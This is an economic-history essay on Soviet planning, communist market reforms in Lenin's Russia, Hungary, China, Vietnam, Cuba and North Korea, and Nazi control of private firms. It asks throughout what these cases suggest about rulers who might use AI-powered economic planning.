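The petitions cover only a small part of the vehicle supply. Heavy industry did badly when it petitioned, but its ministers seldom needed to because they had reserves from the quarterly plans. Lazarev and Gregory suspect that politics influenced those plans in the same way, but they cannot show this from the petitions. In *The wheels of a command economy*, they found that planned distribution was also disorderly. Decrees overturned the plans, and wholesalers kept vehicles for themselves.

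Shortages were therefore useful to the ruler. If anyone with money could have bought a truck, Molotov would have had nothing to give. An AI planner that ended shortages would take this tool away, unless the ruler kept some goods scarce on purpose.

### What Soviet rulers wanted

*What did the Soviet Rulers Maximise?* (Kontorovich and Wein, 2009) argues that Soviet rulers mainly wanted military power. Most Western economists assumed that the rulers wanted the economy to grow as fast as possible, whatever it produced. The paper argues that this would have been irrational, because output is only a means to other ends.

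Party directives and Stalin's own statements linked industrialization to defence. In 1927 a party congress issued directives for the first five-year plan, the first of which called for the fastest possible development of the industries that mattered most for defence. Kontorovich (2013), in *The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization*, adds that Stalin compared his policy to that of Peter the Great, who built factories to supply his army. When Stalin reviewed the plan's results in 1933, he said that without heavy industry the country would have been unarmed.

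Kontorovich accepts that such statements are not conclusive, because rulers may give patriotic reasons for policies they chose on other grounds. The early investments are not conclusive either, because a new steel mill can later supply tanks or washing machines. The rulers' choices after the mills were built are better evidence. Producer goods, a category that included weapons, made up a growing share of industrial output until 1986, when they reached 75 percent, even though official policy since the early 1970s had been to let consumer goods catch up.

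Stalin's successors cared more about consumers than he had. They relied less on terror and had reason to fear discontent. In 1962, a rise in food prices set off protests in Novocherkassk, which troops ended by shooting protesters. But Soviet leaders continued to spend heavily on arms.

### The ruler's loss and the citizens' loss

A ruler who wants an army may lose much less from planning than his citizens do. Suppose a country would produce 100 under markets, with 7 going to defence, 20 to investment and 73 to households. Under central planning it produces only 70, but the ruler divides this in roughly the proportions that the CIA estimated for the Soviet Union in 1951, so defence gets 10, investment 20 and households 40. Output is 30 percent lower and households consume 45 percent less, but defence gets 43 percent more.

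Actual figures from the early 1980s show a similar pattern. The CIA estimated that Soviet output was about 55 percent of American output, but that the Soviet military programmes of 1983 would have cost $235 billion in the United States, 15 percent more than America spent on its own. The comparison probably favours the Soviet Union. The economist Franklyn Holzman criticized the CIA's dollar figures because each country uses more of what it can get cheaply. The Soviet Union did this with conscripts, whose work looks expensive when valued at American wages.

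How much a ruler loses also depends on what he could have taken from a market economy. If he could have taxed private firms enough to spend 14 on defence, planning would cut his military budget from 14 to 10, or about 29 percent, nearly as large as the loss of output. Market democracies have devoted very large shares of output to war, but their voters rarely accept this for decades in peacetime.

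Soviet rulers also could not hold down consumption indefinitely. A CIA analyst argued in 1970 that a modern economy needs skilled workers, who respond better to rewards than to threats, so planners could no longer give consumers only what was left over. Even with these limits, a planned economy's total output is a poor guide to how much its inefficiency restrains the ruler, because a 30 percent loss of output that ruins the supply of clothes may hardly restrain a ruler who wants missiles.

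### The race with America

In the 1950s the Soviet economy grew faster than the American one, and many people expected it to become larger. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, predicted that his country would overtake the United States in output per person by about 1970. In 1961 the Communist Party adopted an official programme that included the goal of surpassing America by the end of the decade.

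American officials took such predictions seriously. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told a congressional committee in 1959 that if Soviet industry kept growing by 8 or 9 percent a year, its gap with American industry would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 unless American industry grew faster. The next year the New York Times reported a CIA forecast that Soviet output would rise 80 percent in a decade, or about 6 percent a year. John F. Kennedy made the economic race an issue in his presidential campaign (Trachtenberg 2018, *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*).

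Students learned the same story from the best-known economics textbook of the time, by Paul Samuelson. *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), a blog post, reports that the 1961 edition put Soviet output at about half the American level and forecast that it could overtake as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. Small differences in growth rates change the date by years. If the American economy grows at 3 percent a year, an economy half its size will catch up in about 24 years at 6 percent growth, or about 36 years at 5 percent.

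By the 1980 edition, nineteen years later, Samuelson had moved the dates to 2002 and 2012, so the earliest was still more than twenty years away. The inconsistency was plainer in a rival textbook by Campbell McConnell. According to *Samuelson Et Al. Goofed on Soviet Union Because of Their Models* (2010), McConnell's 1963 edition put Soviet output at half the American level and growing two to three times as fast, but the 1990 edition still put it at half. If the Soviet economy had grown at 6 percent and the American one at 3 percent during those 27 years, the Soviet economy would have become larger. *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* quotes Samuelson's 1989 edition, which still called the Soviet economy proof that "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive".

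*Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) attributes the textbooks' error partly to simple models that assumed the Soviet economy was efficient and ignored its institutions. Textbook writers also said little about how uncertain the growth figures were. Political sympathy explains the error less well, since some left-wing writers were more cautious than Samuelson.

Some economists doubted the forecasts early on. G. Warren Nutter compared Soviet industry with American industry of decades earlier, when it was at a similar stage of development, and found Soviet growth less exceptional than it seemed. In 1962 Gregory Grossman, an economist at Berkeley, argued that a modern economy was too complex to be run by central commands and needed initiative from many people. In 1966 Nutter told other economists that Soviet leaders faced such hard choices that they might have to change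 their economic system fundamentally.

### What the forecasters got wrong

One mistake was to assume that catch-up growth would continue. The Soviet Union had moved millions of peasants into factories, copied foreign machines and ploughed up unused land. It could not do these things indefinitely, and moving a peasant into a steelworks raises output only once. Frey argues that central control also becomes a handicap when there is little left to copy.

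High investment could not make up for this, although it seemed to give the Soviet Union an advantage. Its rulers could order more investment, whereas Western governments had to leave most of that decision to firms and households. Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist and the leading American specialist on the Soviet economy, was cautiously optimistic about Soviet growth in 1961 partly for this reason. He later changed his mind, and a standard formula shows why:

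growth of output = a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour + growth of productivity.

Capital means machines and buildings, a measures how much output depends on them, and productivity means output from the same workers and machines. Suppose a is 0.4, capital grows by 9 percent a year, and labour and productivity each grow by 1 percent. Output then grows by 5.2 percent. To keep capital growing at 9 percent, investment must also grow by 9 percent a year, so its share of output has to double in about twenty years, perhaps from 25 to 50 percent. If the government holds investment's share steady to protect consumers, output growth eventually falls to about 2.7 percent. If productivity also stops growing, output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce, at 1 percent.

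In 1967 the CIA estimated that Soviet productivity growth had fallen from 2.8 percent a year in the late 1950s to 0.6 percent in the early 1960s. Ten years later it found that productivity itself had declined in the early 1970s.

Prices caused a different kind of error. To add up shoes, tractors and haircuts, statisticians normally value each at its price. In a market, a price partly reflects what buyers will pay, but Soviet officials set most prices themselves. If a factory made 1,000 pairs of shoes at an official price of 10 rubles a pair, the state could count 10,000 rubles of output even if 300 pairs pinched so badly that nobody wore them. In a market, sellers would have marked those shoes down, and the factory would probably have stopped making them. Foreign economists tried to correct Soviet prices, but they could not easily judge the quality of the goods from abroad.

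Official statistics also exaggerated growth. Managers overstated their output to meet their targets, and a factory could slightly change a product, charge more for it and report the higher price as extra production. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that the agency considered Soviet statistics too few and too flawed, so it built its own national accounts from yearbooks, journals and newspapers. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later accused the agency of estimating the Soviet economy at about three times its real size. Trachtenberg thinks the estimates were probably too high, but he considers the evidence for such a large error weak. He argues that an economy about a third the size of the CIA's estimate could hardly have supported the Soviet armed forces.

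The CIA also corrected its growth forecasts long before the textbooks did. In January 1964 it reported that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963, partly because of bad harvests. It expected growth to recover, but no longer expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States quickly. It later estimated that Soviet output fell from 58 percent of the American level in 1975 to 55 percent in the early 1980s.

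### Why growth slowed

Soviet output more than doubled between 1960 and the mid-1980s, according to *USSR* (1987), a CIA study. But growth slowed from about 4 percent a year between 1969 and 1975 to 2 percent over the next ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev’s Economy*. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) compared Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 with that of other countries, allowing for how much each had invested in machines and education. On this measure the Soviet record was the worst in the world, though many countries grew more slowly.

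Easterly and Fischer argued that Soviet growth slowed because machines were poor substitutes for workers. If ten seamstresses already have a sewing machine each, ten more machines add little output when every machine needs its own seamstress, but a lot when one seamstress can run two. On this account, growth could slow even though productivity kept rising at the same rate. They did not blame heavy investment itself, because Japan and South Korea had also increased their capital faster than their output.

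The explanation is uncertain. Beare's *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* identifies a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's calculations that substantially changes the results, and they published a reply. The cause matters for a future planner because labour-replacing AI could remove the limit if Soviet factories mainly lacked workers to run their machines, but more robots would not be enough if they mainly lacked managers willing to try new methods.

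Military spending may have contributed to the slowdown, though Easterly and Fischer found only some evidence of a modest effect. The CIA at first blamed military spending but had changed its mind by 1970, because its figures showed that the defence share had fallen since the mid-1950s while growth was slowing. It later more than doubled its defence estimate for 1970, which weakens its reason for changing its mind.

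### What governments did when planning seemed to work

The 1950s and early 1960s are a rough test of what governments do when planning looks viable. Samuelson forecast that the Soviet planned economy would grow faster than its rivals, so other countries had a reason to copy it.

The United States did not copy Soviet planning, even though Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union might use its growing output to destroy America. His administration adopted modestly expansionary policies, and American growth roughly doubled from its rate in the late 1950s. This counts somewhat against Wei Dai's prediction that governments would nationalize to avoid falling behind. However, the Soviet economy was still only half the size of the American one, and even in an optimistic forecast it would take a generation to overtake it. A rival that was already ahead might have frightened Americans into more drastic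 measures.

India came closer to the Soviet model. Its second five-year plan, which began in 1956, concentrated on heavy industry. The government reserved industries such as steel for new state firms but left most farms and shops in private hands. In 1959 the ruling Congress party called for villagers to pool their land in cooperative farms, but farmers and some of its own politicians objected, and the government never carried the policy out. Political opposition seems to have mattered more than any fear that output would fall. But Congress had to win elections, so the case is weaker evidence of what a dictator would have done.

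Some authoritarian rulers went further. In 1961 Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalized Egypt's banks and most of its large industry, though most farmland stayed private. He wanted to fund his development plan and break the power of wealthy families. Fidel Castro's government took over Cuba's large firms in 1960, and in 1968 it seized more than 50,000 small businesses, including bars and street stalls. Control and ideology explain the 1968 seizures better than hope of higher output does, because Soviet growth had slowed by then and Soviet planning was not admired for how it ran small businesses.

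Most governments that admired Soviet growth therefore stopped well short of a command economy. This suggests that believing in planning was not enough to create one, at least where private owners had political influence. But there were also practical obstacles. India had tens of millions of farms, and its government could not have found enough trained officials to tell each one what to grow. AI could do much of that work, so a future ruler who believed in planning might be able to go further than Nehru or Nasser.

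## Why did communist regimes turn to markets?

If the inefficiency of planning restrains rulers, we would expect some leaders of command economies to give up part of their control. Lenin let Russian peasants trade in 1921, and communist governments in Hungary, China, Vietnam and the Soviet Union later loosened their own plans. These leaders had few private owners to fear, so they could have kept full control if they had been willing to accept the inefficiency. But a leader may also loosen control to prevent a revolt. In that case, a more efficient plan would have persuaded him to keep control only if it had also satisfied the potential rebels.

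### Lenin's retreat

During the civil war the Bolsheviks took whatever grain they thought a peasant household did not need for food and seed. Peasants had little reason to grow more than they needed, and many sowed less land. By early 1921 people were leaving the hungry cities, workers were on strike in Petrograd, peasants were in revolt in several provinces, and the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base had rebelled.

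In March Lenin replaced the seizures with a tax paid in grain, which began the New Economic Policy (NEP). *Lenin Introduces NEP* explains that he set the tax well below the old quotas and let peasants sell what was left. If the tax was 20 sacks, a family that grew 120 kept 100, and it would also keep any extra sacks it grew.

In *Report On The Substitution Of A Tax In Kind*, Lenin told a party congress that the tax was "primarily and mainly a political question", because the peasants would not go on living as they had. He accepted that free trade meant turning back towards capitalism, and admitted that the government had nationalized too much. A week earlier, in *Letter to Alexander Tsiurupa, March 8, 1921*, Lenin (1921) had warned his food commissar that without trade "we shall collapse".

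Lenin gave up little that his power depended on. According to *Commanding Heights of the Economy*, the state leased small workshops to private owners who hired no more than ten or twenty workers, but kept the banks, railways, mines, foreign trade and most large industry. The same congress banned factions within the party, and the army crushed the Kronstadt rebellion. In notes for his speech, Lenin wrote that flexible manoeuvring required "the greatest firmness of the apparatus".

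The policy worked quickly. Twenty months later, Lenin (1922) reported in *Fourth Congress of the Communist International* that peasant uprisings had almost stopped and that the state had collected hundreds of millions of poods of grain (a pood is about 16 kilograms) with hardly any coercion.

Inefficiency led Lenin to turn to markets only after it had caused hunger and revolt. A better plan might not have prevented this, because the state had very few manufactured goods to give peasants for their grain, and no calculation could have produced them.

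### Hungary's firms without targets

János Kádár took power in Hungary when Soviet troops crushed the revolt of 1956. After jailing and executing rebels, he tried to win over everyone else with better living standards. But by the mid-1960s growth was slowing, and Hungary was struggling to make goods that foreigners would buy. In January 1968 the government stopped giving firms compulsory yearly targets. Managers could choose what to make and were supposed to earn a profit, though officials still set many prices. The party kept ownership of the firms, the power to appoint managers, and control of most large investments.

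Hungarian managers soon learned that the state would rescue a firm that made losses. A manager who was short of 10 million forints could cut costs or ask the ministry for the money, and asking was easier. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint.

The party began to reverse the reform in 1972, when it put about fifty of the largest firms back under close ministry supervision. The economy was growing well at the time, but managers of big firms and union officials disliked the new competition and the rising incomes of traders and farmers, and Soviet leaders distrusted the reform. The party resumed reform at the end of the decade, as the country's debts to Western banks grew.

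### How China reformed

Mao died in 1976, and within a month his successors had arrested his closest allies. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was the most powerful man in China. The country grew barely more grain per person than it had twenty years earlier, and that autumn Deng had visited Japan and Singapore and seen how far ahead they were. No revolt or bankruptcy forced him to turn to markets, so China is the strongest evidence that inefficiency alone can persuade rulers to give up control. But the party had also lost much of its standing in the Cultural Revolution, and Deng needed a way to regain it.

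The first big change was in farming. Villagers had worked in teams and shared the harvest according to points they earned for labour. In a team of thirty families, a family whose extra work produced another 90 kilograms of rice might get only 3 kilograms of it. In late 1978 families in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their team's land among themselves, and sympathetic provincial leaders let such experiments continue. The team still owned the land, but each family delivered a quota and kept the rest. Sun and Chen report in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* that about 1 percent of teams had switched to household farming by the end of 1979, and 98 percent by the end of 1983.

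Jin, Huang and Rozelle, in *Agricultural Productivity in China*, estimate that farm output and productivity grew by 5 to 10 percent a year between 1978 and 1985. Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, used data from different provinces over time and attributed about half of the growth in output between 1978 and 1984 to the switch from collective to household farming. Higher state prices for crops also helped, mainly because farmers responded by using more inputs, but other market reforms had very little effect.

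The estimate may be too high, because agricultural research was also raising yields. The gain also came only once. *Agricultural productivity growth in China* reports that farm productivity rose by 55 percent between 1979 and 1984, but the effect of household farming then faded. Still, the gain suggests that collective farming had wasted a great deal, mostly because incentives were weak. AI could have reduced this waste only by watching the workers more closely or by doing the work itself.

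Industry changed more gradually, through dual-track prices. Suppose a steel mill had to deliver 100 tonnes under the plan at 600 yuan a tonne, and one more tonne cost 900 yuan to make. Under the old system, the mill would lose 300 yuan on the extra tonne. From the mid-1980s, it could sell steel beyond its quota at the market price, perhaps 1,200 yuan, and make 300 yuan. Factories entitled to cheap steel still received it, so they had little reason to oppose the change. If the mill's output grew to 250 tonnes while its quota stayed at 100, the plan's share of that output fell to 40 percent.

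The two prices also created rents, because an official could make 600 yuan by diverting a tonne from the plan to the market. Anger at this profiteering, together with rising prices, helped bring protesters onto the streets in 1989. The party sent in the army, which killed hundreds of people and perhaps many more. The party then slowed the reforms, but Deng revived them in 1992 with a tour of the southern provinces.

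Much of the growth came from township and village firms, which local governments owned or sponsored. A township could keep much of the profit from a brick kiln or a shirt factory, but it could not print money to rescue a failing one, so it faced a harder budget constraint than a national ministry did. These firms employed 28 million people in 1978 and 135 million in 1996. Deng said in 1987 that the leadership had not foreseen their success.

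Meanwhile the party kept control of senior appointments and credit, so Deng could stop planning the output of goods such as shirts without giving up much power over the people who made them. The party's personnel departments chose provincial governors and the heads of the large state firms and banks. The state banks took in most of the country's savings and lent them largely to state firms. A private manufacturer could grow rich, but he depended on officials for loans, land and permits.

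### Vietnam after the war

After winning the war in 1975, Vietnam's communists tried to collectivize the farms of the south. Farmers resisted, and rice ran short. Some local officials quietly let families farm their own plots, and the party legalized a version of this in 1981. But the government was also paying for an occupation of Cambodia and printing money to cover the losses of state firms, and in 1986 prices rose by several hundred percent.

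Le Duan, the long-serving leader of Vietnam's Communist Party, died in July 1986. In December a party congress adopted *doi moi*, or renovation. Over the next three years the government gave families long-term rights to use land and freed most prices, and by 1989 Vietnam had gone from importing rice to being one of its largest exporters. The party kept the largest firms, legal ownership of the land and its monopoly on power.

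*Turning Back the Clock* (Noland 2024) contrasts Vietnam with North Korea. Both lost Soviet aid. Vietnam responded by reforming and exporting more, while North Korea made no reforms and cut consumption. The loss of aid helps explain why Vietnam kept reforming, but it is a weaker explanation for why Vietnam started, since the country was still receiving large Soviet subsidies in 1986.

### Why Soviet workers stopped obeying

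When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, growth had been slow for a decade. The price of oil, the country's main export, then fell by about half in 1986. A 1987 law gave state firms more freedom to decide what to make and how much to pay, and a 1988 law allowed private cooperatives. No revolt forced these changes, so they support the view that poor economic performance can lead a ruler to reform.

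Gorbachev then gave up much of the party control that Deng had kept. In 1988 he removed party officials from much of the management of the economy, and in 1989 he held elections in which many candidates faced real opponents. He left shop prices fixed while wages rose, which lengthened the queues.

*Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (Harrison, 2002) explains what happened next with a model of a dictator and a producer. The dictator pays inspectors to check output, rewards effort and punishes slacking. Suppose a miner finds a day of hard work as bad as losing 10 rubles, and expects a punishment as bad as losing 6 rubles if he slacks. A reward of 4 rubles is then enough to keep him working hard. If he stops expecting punishment, he needs 10. A dictator who can afford only 8 must either make his threats believable again by punishing a strike, which is costly,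 or give in.

Soviet leaders hid the cost of coercion and built a reputation for never yielding, so workers did not know when punishment had become too expensive. As late as 1983, Yuri Andropov tightened discipline, and effort improved for a few years. Output kept growing through 1989. That summer, miners across the country went on strike, and Gorbachev offered them concessions instead of punishing them. In Harrison's account, other workers then saw that they could defy the state too. Production began to collapse the next year, and real incomes fell by a third in four years.

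Harrison considers several other explanations. He finds little evidence that the burden of defence spending had damaged growth in living standards. Budget deficits mattered, but the government had largely created them itself. Gorbachev's choices mattered too, but they do not explain why the system was so fragile that nobody could undo them. The timing fits Harrison's account well. However, the strikes came in the same two years as competitive elections and the republics' push for independence, and these causes cannot be fully separated by studying a single collapse.

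The model also suggests how AI could help a planner who has no interest in markets. Harrison thinks the rising cost of checking output would eventually have destroyed the Soviet system even without the strikes. Cheap automated inspection could have postponed the collapse, but it would not have made Gorbachev willing to punish the miners.

### What made the leaders change course?

Low growth made reform attractive to communist regimes everywhere, but it does not explain well when they reformed. Soviet leaders tolerated slow growth for ten years before Gorbachev, and North Korea's rulers did not reform even when their economy shrank for most of the 1990s.

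A leader's death explains the timing better. In China, Vietnam and the Soviet Union, reform came soon after a leader died. The new leaders could drop a policy without admitting that they had been wrong, which Stalin and Mao had found very hard. But a death was neither necessary nor sufficient for reform. Lenin reversed his own policy, and Kádár had ruled for more than eleven years when he introduced reforms. In North Korea, Kim Jong Il kept his father's system after succeeding him in 1994.

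The military competition explanation fits the Soviet Union best, because Soviet generals worried about American electronics. It fits China poorly, since Deng put defence last among his four "modernizations" and announced in 1985 that he would cut the army by a million men. It also fits poorly for Vietnam, whose leaders saved money by ending a war.

Money trouble pushed Vietnam in 1986 and Hungary when it returned to reform, while the worst Soviet deficits came after the reforms had begun.

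A richer neighbour could encourage reform or discourage it. Chinese officials could see Hong Kong from Guangdong, and people risked their lives to swim there. The officials responded by opening a special zone for foreign investors next door, in Shenzhen. A rich South Korea is more dangerous to North Korea's regime, because citizens who learned how southerners live might ask why the North should be a separate state. East Germany's rulers had the same problem with West Germany, and they reformed less than Hungary's.

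In most of these cases, leaders turned to markets after inefficiency had begun to endanger the regime, or when a new leader judged that growth would make it safer. They mostly gave up control of farms, shops and small workshops, where officials wasted the most and private owners were too small to challenge them. They kept control of banks, heavy industry and appointments. We would expect this pattern if rulers weighed lost output against lost control in each industry. If AI reduced the waste in farms and shops, rulers would lose their main reason for giving them up.

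### Taking the concessions back

If leaders tolerated markets only because of an emergency, we would expect them to suppress markets again once it had passed. The end of the NEP seems to fit. By 1927 production had roughly recovered to its pre-war level, and within three years Stalin was forcing peasants into collective farms. Stalin (1929) wrote that the party had made good use of its retreat to launch an offensive. But he had an interest in presenting his policy as Lenin's plan, and Lenin had told the congress in 1921 that remaking the small farmer would take generations, by which he meant decades.

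Stalin also ended the NEP during a new emergency, the grain crisis of 1927, but he used force where Lenin had responded to a shortage by allowing trade. The government's strength had changed more than its need for grain. The civil war was over, the state had a functioning police and army, and the peasants no longer had a rebellion to join.

Cuba is a clearer case of repeated loosening and tightening. In 1980 Fidel Castro's government allowed markets where farmers could sell what they had left after meeting state quotas. Castro closed them in 1986, complaining that middlemen were getting rich, and called for volunteer work in place of bonuses. Cuba had stopped paying its Western creditors by then, but Soviet subsidies kept the state supplied. When the subsidies ended, the economy shrank by about a third. Castro legalized many kinds of self-employment in 1993 and reopened the farmers' markets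 in 1994, two months after a riot in Havana. In 2004, with cheap oil arriving from Venezuela, the government stopped issuing new licences for dozens of private trades.

North Korea's markets grew out of a famine that killed perhaps 600,000 to 1 million people in the 1990s. The state had no food to hand out, so families, factories and even army units began to trade. Noland adds that officials made fortunes by diverting food aid and selling it, which gave them a reason to tolerate markets. He writes that the government has since typically relaxed control in hard times and reasserted it when it felt confident.

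Kim Jong Un, who took over in 2011, at first gave firms more freedom. Lankov (2015), in *Kim Jong Deng*, argued that North Korea was choosing market reforms. Kim later moved back toward state control. Asiapress' *North Korea's Economy Through a Large-Scale Price Survey (3)* (2026) reports that the government opened trial grain shops around 2019 and banned the sale of rice and corn in markets around January 2023. The shops often ran short at first. By 2025 people with money could generally buy what they needed, but prices had risen and the northern provinces got little rice. Farms must also sell to the state. Jeon and Kang (2026) quote a resident who says that out of 10 tonnes of grain, 3 go to the state, 4 to nearby factories and 3 to the farm's own needs.

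Other goods have followed. According to Asiapress' *North Korea's Economy Seen Through a Large-Scale Price Survey (2)* (2026), factories must supply state shops first, and market traders have to buy their stock from those shops at prices the shops set. Enforcement was still intense this autumn. Asiapress' *This is going too far!* (2026) reports that in October soldiers took 30 kilograms of corn from a woman carrying it to her daughter, although she had the permit required to move more than 15 kilograms. She complained to the city's party committee, which began investigating the soldiers.

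These reports come from a few informants, mostly near the Chinese border, and the state's monopoly is probably incomplete. 38 North's *Beyond State Control* (2025) describes traders who sell in back alleys because state shops have too little stock or poor goods. It also concludes that the government has put political control ahead of economic efficiency. Money may be a second motive, since the state can buy grain cheaply and sell it for more, but Noland could not establish how much it gains.

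Kim tightened control of the economy during hard times, rebuilding the grain monopoly in the years after 2021. In *Successes and Challenges of North Korea's Five-Year Plan for Economic Development*, Lim (2026) names sanctions and the closure of the border during the pandemic as the main obstacles to the economy in this period. Foreign trade fell almost to nothing. The closed border hurt the traders, who had made their living from Chinese goods, and left the state as the main supplier. The collapse of the 1990s had the opposite effect, because the state ran out of food first.

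North Korea's economy has since recovered. Lee (2026), in *From Recovery to Development*, cites an estimate by South Korea's central bank that it grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, its third year of growth. The government's new five-year plan strengthens central control while keeping some market methods. Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea’s surprising economic success will be short-lived, report suggests*, reports that a South Korean think tank attributes much of the growth to arms production for Russia's war in Ukraine. Russian orders may have helped Kim keep the controls, but the orders came too late to be his reason for introducing them.

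The reversals therefore only partly support the idea that rulers drop markets once an emergency is over. Hungary in 1972 and Cuba in 2004 fit it well, but Stalin and Kim tightened control during a crisis. In most of these cases the ruler had a source of food or income independent of the traders he was suppressing: grain he could now take by force, Soviet subsidies, Venezuelan oil, or control of the border. AI that ran state farms and shops well would be another such source.

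China and Vietnam have not gone back to collective farming. China barred private traders from the grain market in 1998, but it left the farms with the families and readmitted the traders a few years later. By then most Chinese worked outside the state sector, many officials had profited from the reforms, and the party relied on growth to justify its rule. Cuba had only about 200,000 licensed self-employed workers at their peak in the 1990s, so Castro could restrict them without losing much output.

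## How did Nazi Germany direct an economy that stayed mostly private?

The communist leaders who turned to markets already controlled nearly everything and chose what to give back. When Adolf Hitler took power in Germany in January 1933, by contrast, the economy was largely private, and he left most of it in private hands. Within six years, German industry was equipping the country for a world war. Hitler's officials had taken over many of the owners' decisions without taking most of their firms or planning the whole economy. A ruler who can direct private firms this way has less to gain from an AI planner than one might expect.

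### Permits, prices and contracts

Officials had early power over any firm that needed imports because they decided who got foreign currency. Germany bought much of its iron ore, oil, rubber and cotton abroad, and an earlier government had introduced currency controls in 1931. Hitler's government kept the official value of the mark too high, which made foreign goods look cheap, so importers wanted more foreign currency than exporters earned. If officials refused currency to a cotton mill, it had to cut output or switch to synthetic fibres.

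The government also abolished the trade unions in 1933 and appointed "trustees of labour" to oversee pay. In 1936 it banned raising prices above their level on 17 October that year. When the price of a scarce good cannot rise, buyers want more of it than there is and somebody has to decide who gets it, so price controls gave officials a reason to ration.

The Nazi government steered investment by limiting dividends to 6 percent and interest rates to 4.5 percent, so a very profitable firm could not attract investors by paying them more. Most of the money went to the government instead. In *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s*, Temin (1991) reports that private securities fell from over half of new issues in 1933 and 1934 to about 10 percent in 1935–38. Firms could still invest their own profits, but Hayes (2008) reports in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* that the tax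 on those profits rose from 20 percent in 1935 to 55 percent in 1942. Temin adds that the largest firms were mostly exempt.

When firms hesitated to make what the government wanted, it offered them long-term contracts at guaranteed prices. In December 1933 it promised the giant chemicals company IG Farben a price for petrol made from coal that would cover its costs and pay 5 percent on its investment. Imported petrol was far cheaper, so the company could not have sold much of its own without this promise.

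A 1933 law let the economics minister force firms into cartels, which fixed prices and shared out production. The government also sorted industry into 13 groups with many subgroups, so officials could deal with one organization instead of thousands of firms.

In 1936 Hitler put Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, in charge of a Four Year Plan to make Germany less dependent on imports and ready for war. Göring's staff set quotas for products such as steel, aluminium, explosives and synthetic rubber, and issued permits for materials. When the Deckenbach mine in the Ruhr wanted to expand in 1937, it received a standard form with the type and amount of steel it could buy. A number on the form showed the steelworks how urgent the order was. The form also carried a warning that acquiring materials for any other purpose would count as economic sabotage, an offence for which a manager could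 be sent to a concentration camp.

Despite its name, the Four Year Plan was not central planning. Soviet planners at least tried to match the supply of important goods to their uses, but Göring's staff did not check whether their projects together needed more steel than Germany made. In 1937 steel output fell so far short of the quotas that Göring considered abandoning them by decree.

### What Degussa could not build

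Degussa, a chemicals and metals company in Frankfurt, is an example of how these controls worked together. In early 1939 it wanted to build new factories for sodium and hydrogen peroxide, two of its most important products. It needed building permits and materials, but the official responsible for chemicals, a former IG Farben employee named Johannes Eckell, refused both until 1942. By then there was too little time to finish either factory before the war ended. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben and its lead in peroxide to state-founded plants and a better-connected competitor.

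Meanwhile the company expanded in directions the government favoured. It agreed to make carbon black, which strengthens tyres, because it expected long-term profits. But Hayes argues that without the government's influence it would not have expanded so fast, or built the plant at Gleiwitz, where the state wanted it.

Degussa's head office even lost control of spending within the company. When money ran short in 1938, the chairman tried to cut investment, but several division heads preferred to keep expanding with government help. One subsidiary, the Auergesellschaft, went on borrowing and spending until 1945 because the Defence Ministry, its customer, backed the subsidiary's managers. So officials could influence a private firm by finding allies inside it, without putting anyone on its board.

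### The firms the state took

Most owners kept their firms, but they knew that some others had lost theirs. The aircraft maker Hugo Junkers refused to do what the government wanted, and it forced him out, with compensation, within about a year of Hitler taking power. In 1934 Hjalmar Schacht, who then ran economic policy, made private companies pay for a new synthetic fuel company, Brabag.

The largest case involved iron ore. The steelmakers of the Ruhr preferred to buy rich ore from Sweden, because the poor ore at Salzgitter in central Germany cost more to mine and smelt. Göring wanted German ore whatever it cost. In July 1937 he announced that the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, a new majority state-owned company, would take over the ore fields and give their owners a minority of the shares. *Between Coercion and Cooperation* (Stallbaumer 1999) describes how the steelmakers drafted a joint protest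 while Göring listened through hidden microphones and telephone taps. He then hinted that he regarded their opposition as sabotage. Several of them, including the coal and steel magnate Friedrich Flick, refused to sign, and the protest collapsed. By 1941 the Reichswerke had more than half a million workers.

### Did owners have a choice?

Historians disagree about how far such threats explain what other firms did. Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that firms still had "ample scope to devise their own production and investment profiles". Even for war projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered firms several contracts to choose from. Buchheim thinks managers never took talk of nationalization seriously, because nationalizing firms would have done the regime more harm than good.

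Hayes calls their main claims half-truths. He accepts that the regime preferred offers to force and had no central plan, but argues that managers weighed each offer knowing what might follow a refusal. In October 1938 Göring told industry to earn another billion marks from exports within a year, or he would appoint a commissioner with power to seize whole sectors. In a private record of the discussion that followed, a steel executive, probably Ernst Poensgen, wrote that if industry gave the state cause for complaint, "an expropriation will not be avoidable". Göring's threat partly came true a year later, when the government appointed a coal commissioner with power to dictate how much the mines produced and who received the coal.

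Scherner points out that the state seldom used such force after 1936–37. Hayes replies that it no longer had to, because it had already made examples of some firms. Seizures would be rare whether the threats worked or nobody believed them, so counting seizures cannot settle the dispute. Private records and what happened to firms that refused are better evidence. Poensgen's record supports Hayes, though it dates from the height of a quarrel.

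IG Farben's experience with synthetic fibres partly supports each side. The company did not want to expand as fast as the government wished, and it kept its factories. But the government helped finance five regional companies to compete with it. Hayes says managers generally feared losing markets to such rivals more than they feared nationalization. In 1940 IG Farben executives argued for joining the government's aluminium project in Norway partly because the Reichswerke might otherwise take their place.

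Hayes concedes that Buchheim and Scherner may be right about smaller firms. Degussa's blocked factories are strong evidence against the view that large firms could invest as they liked, though the most damaging delays came in wartime. According to Schanetzky in *Big Steel and World War II*, later studies have found less coercion than many historians once assumed, but the question is still disputed. As long as a factory makes shells, it may not matter much to a ruler whether the owner agrees because the contract is good or because refusing is dangerous.

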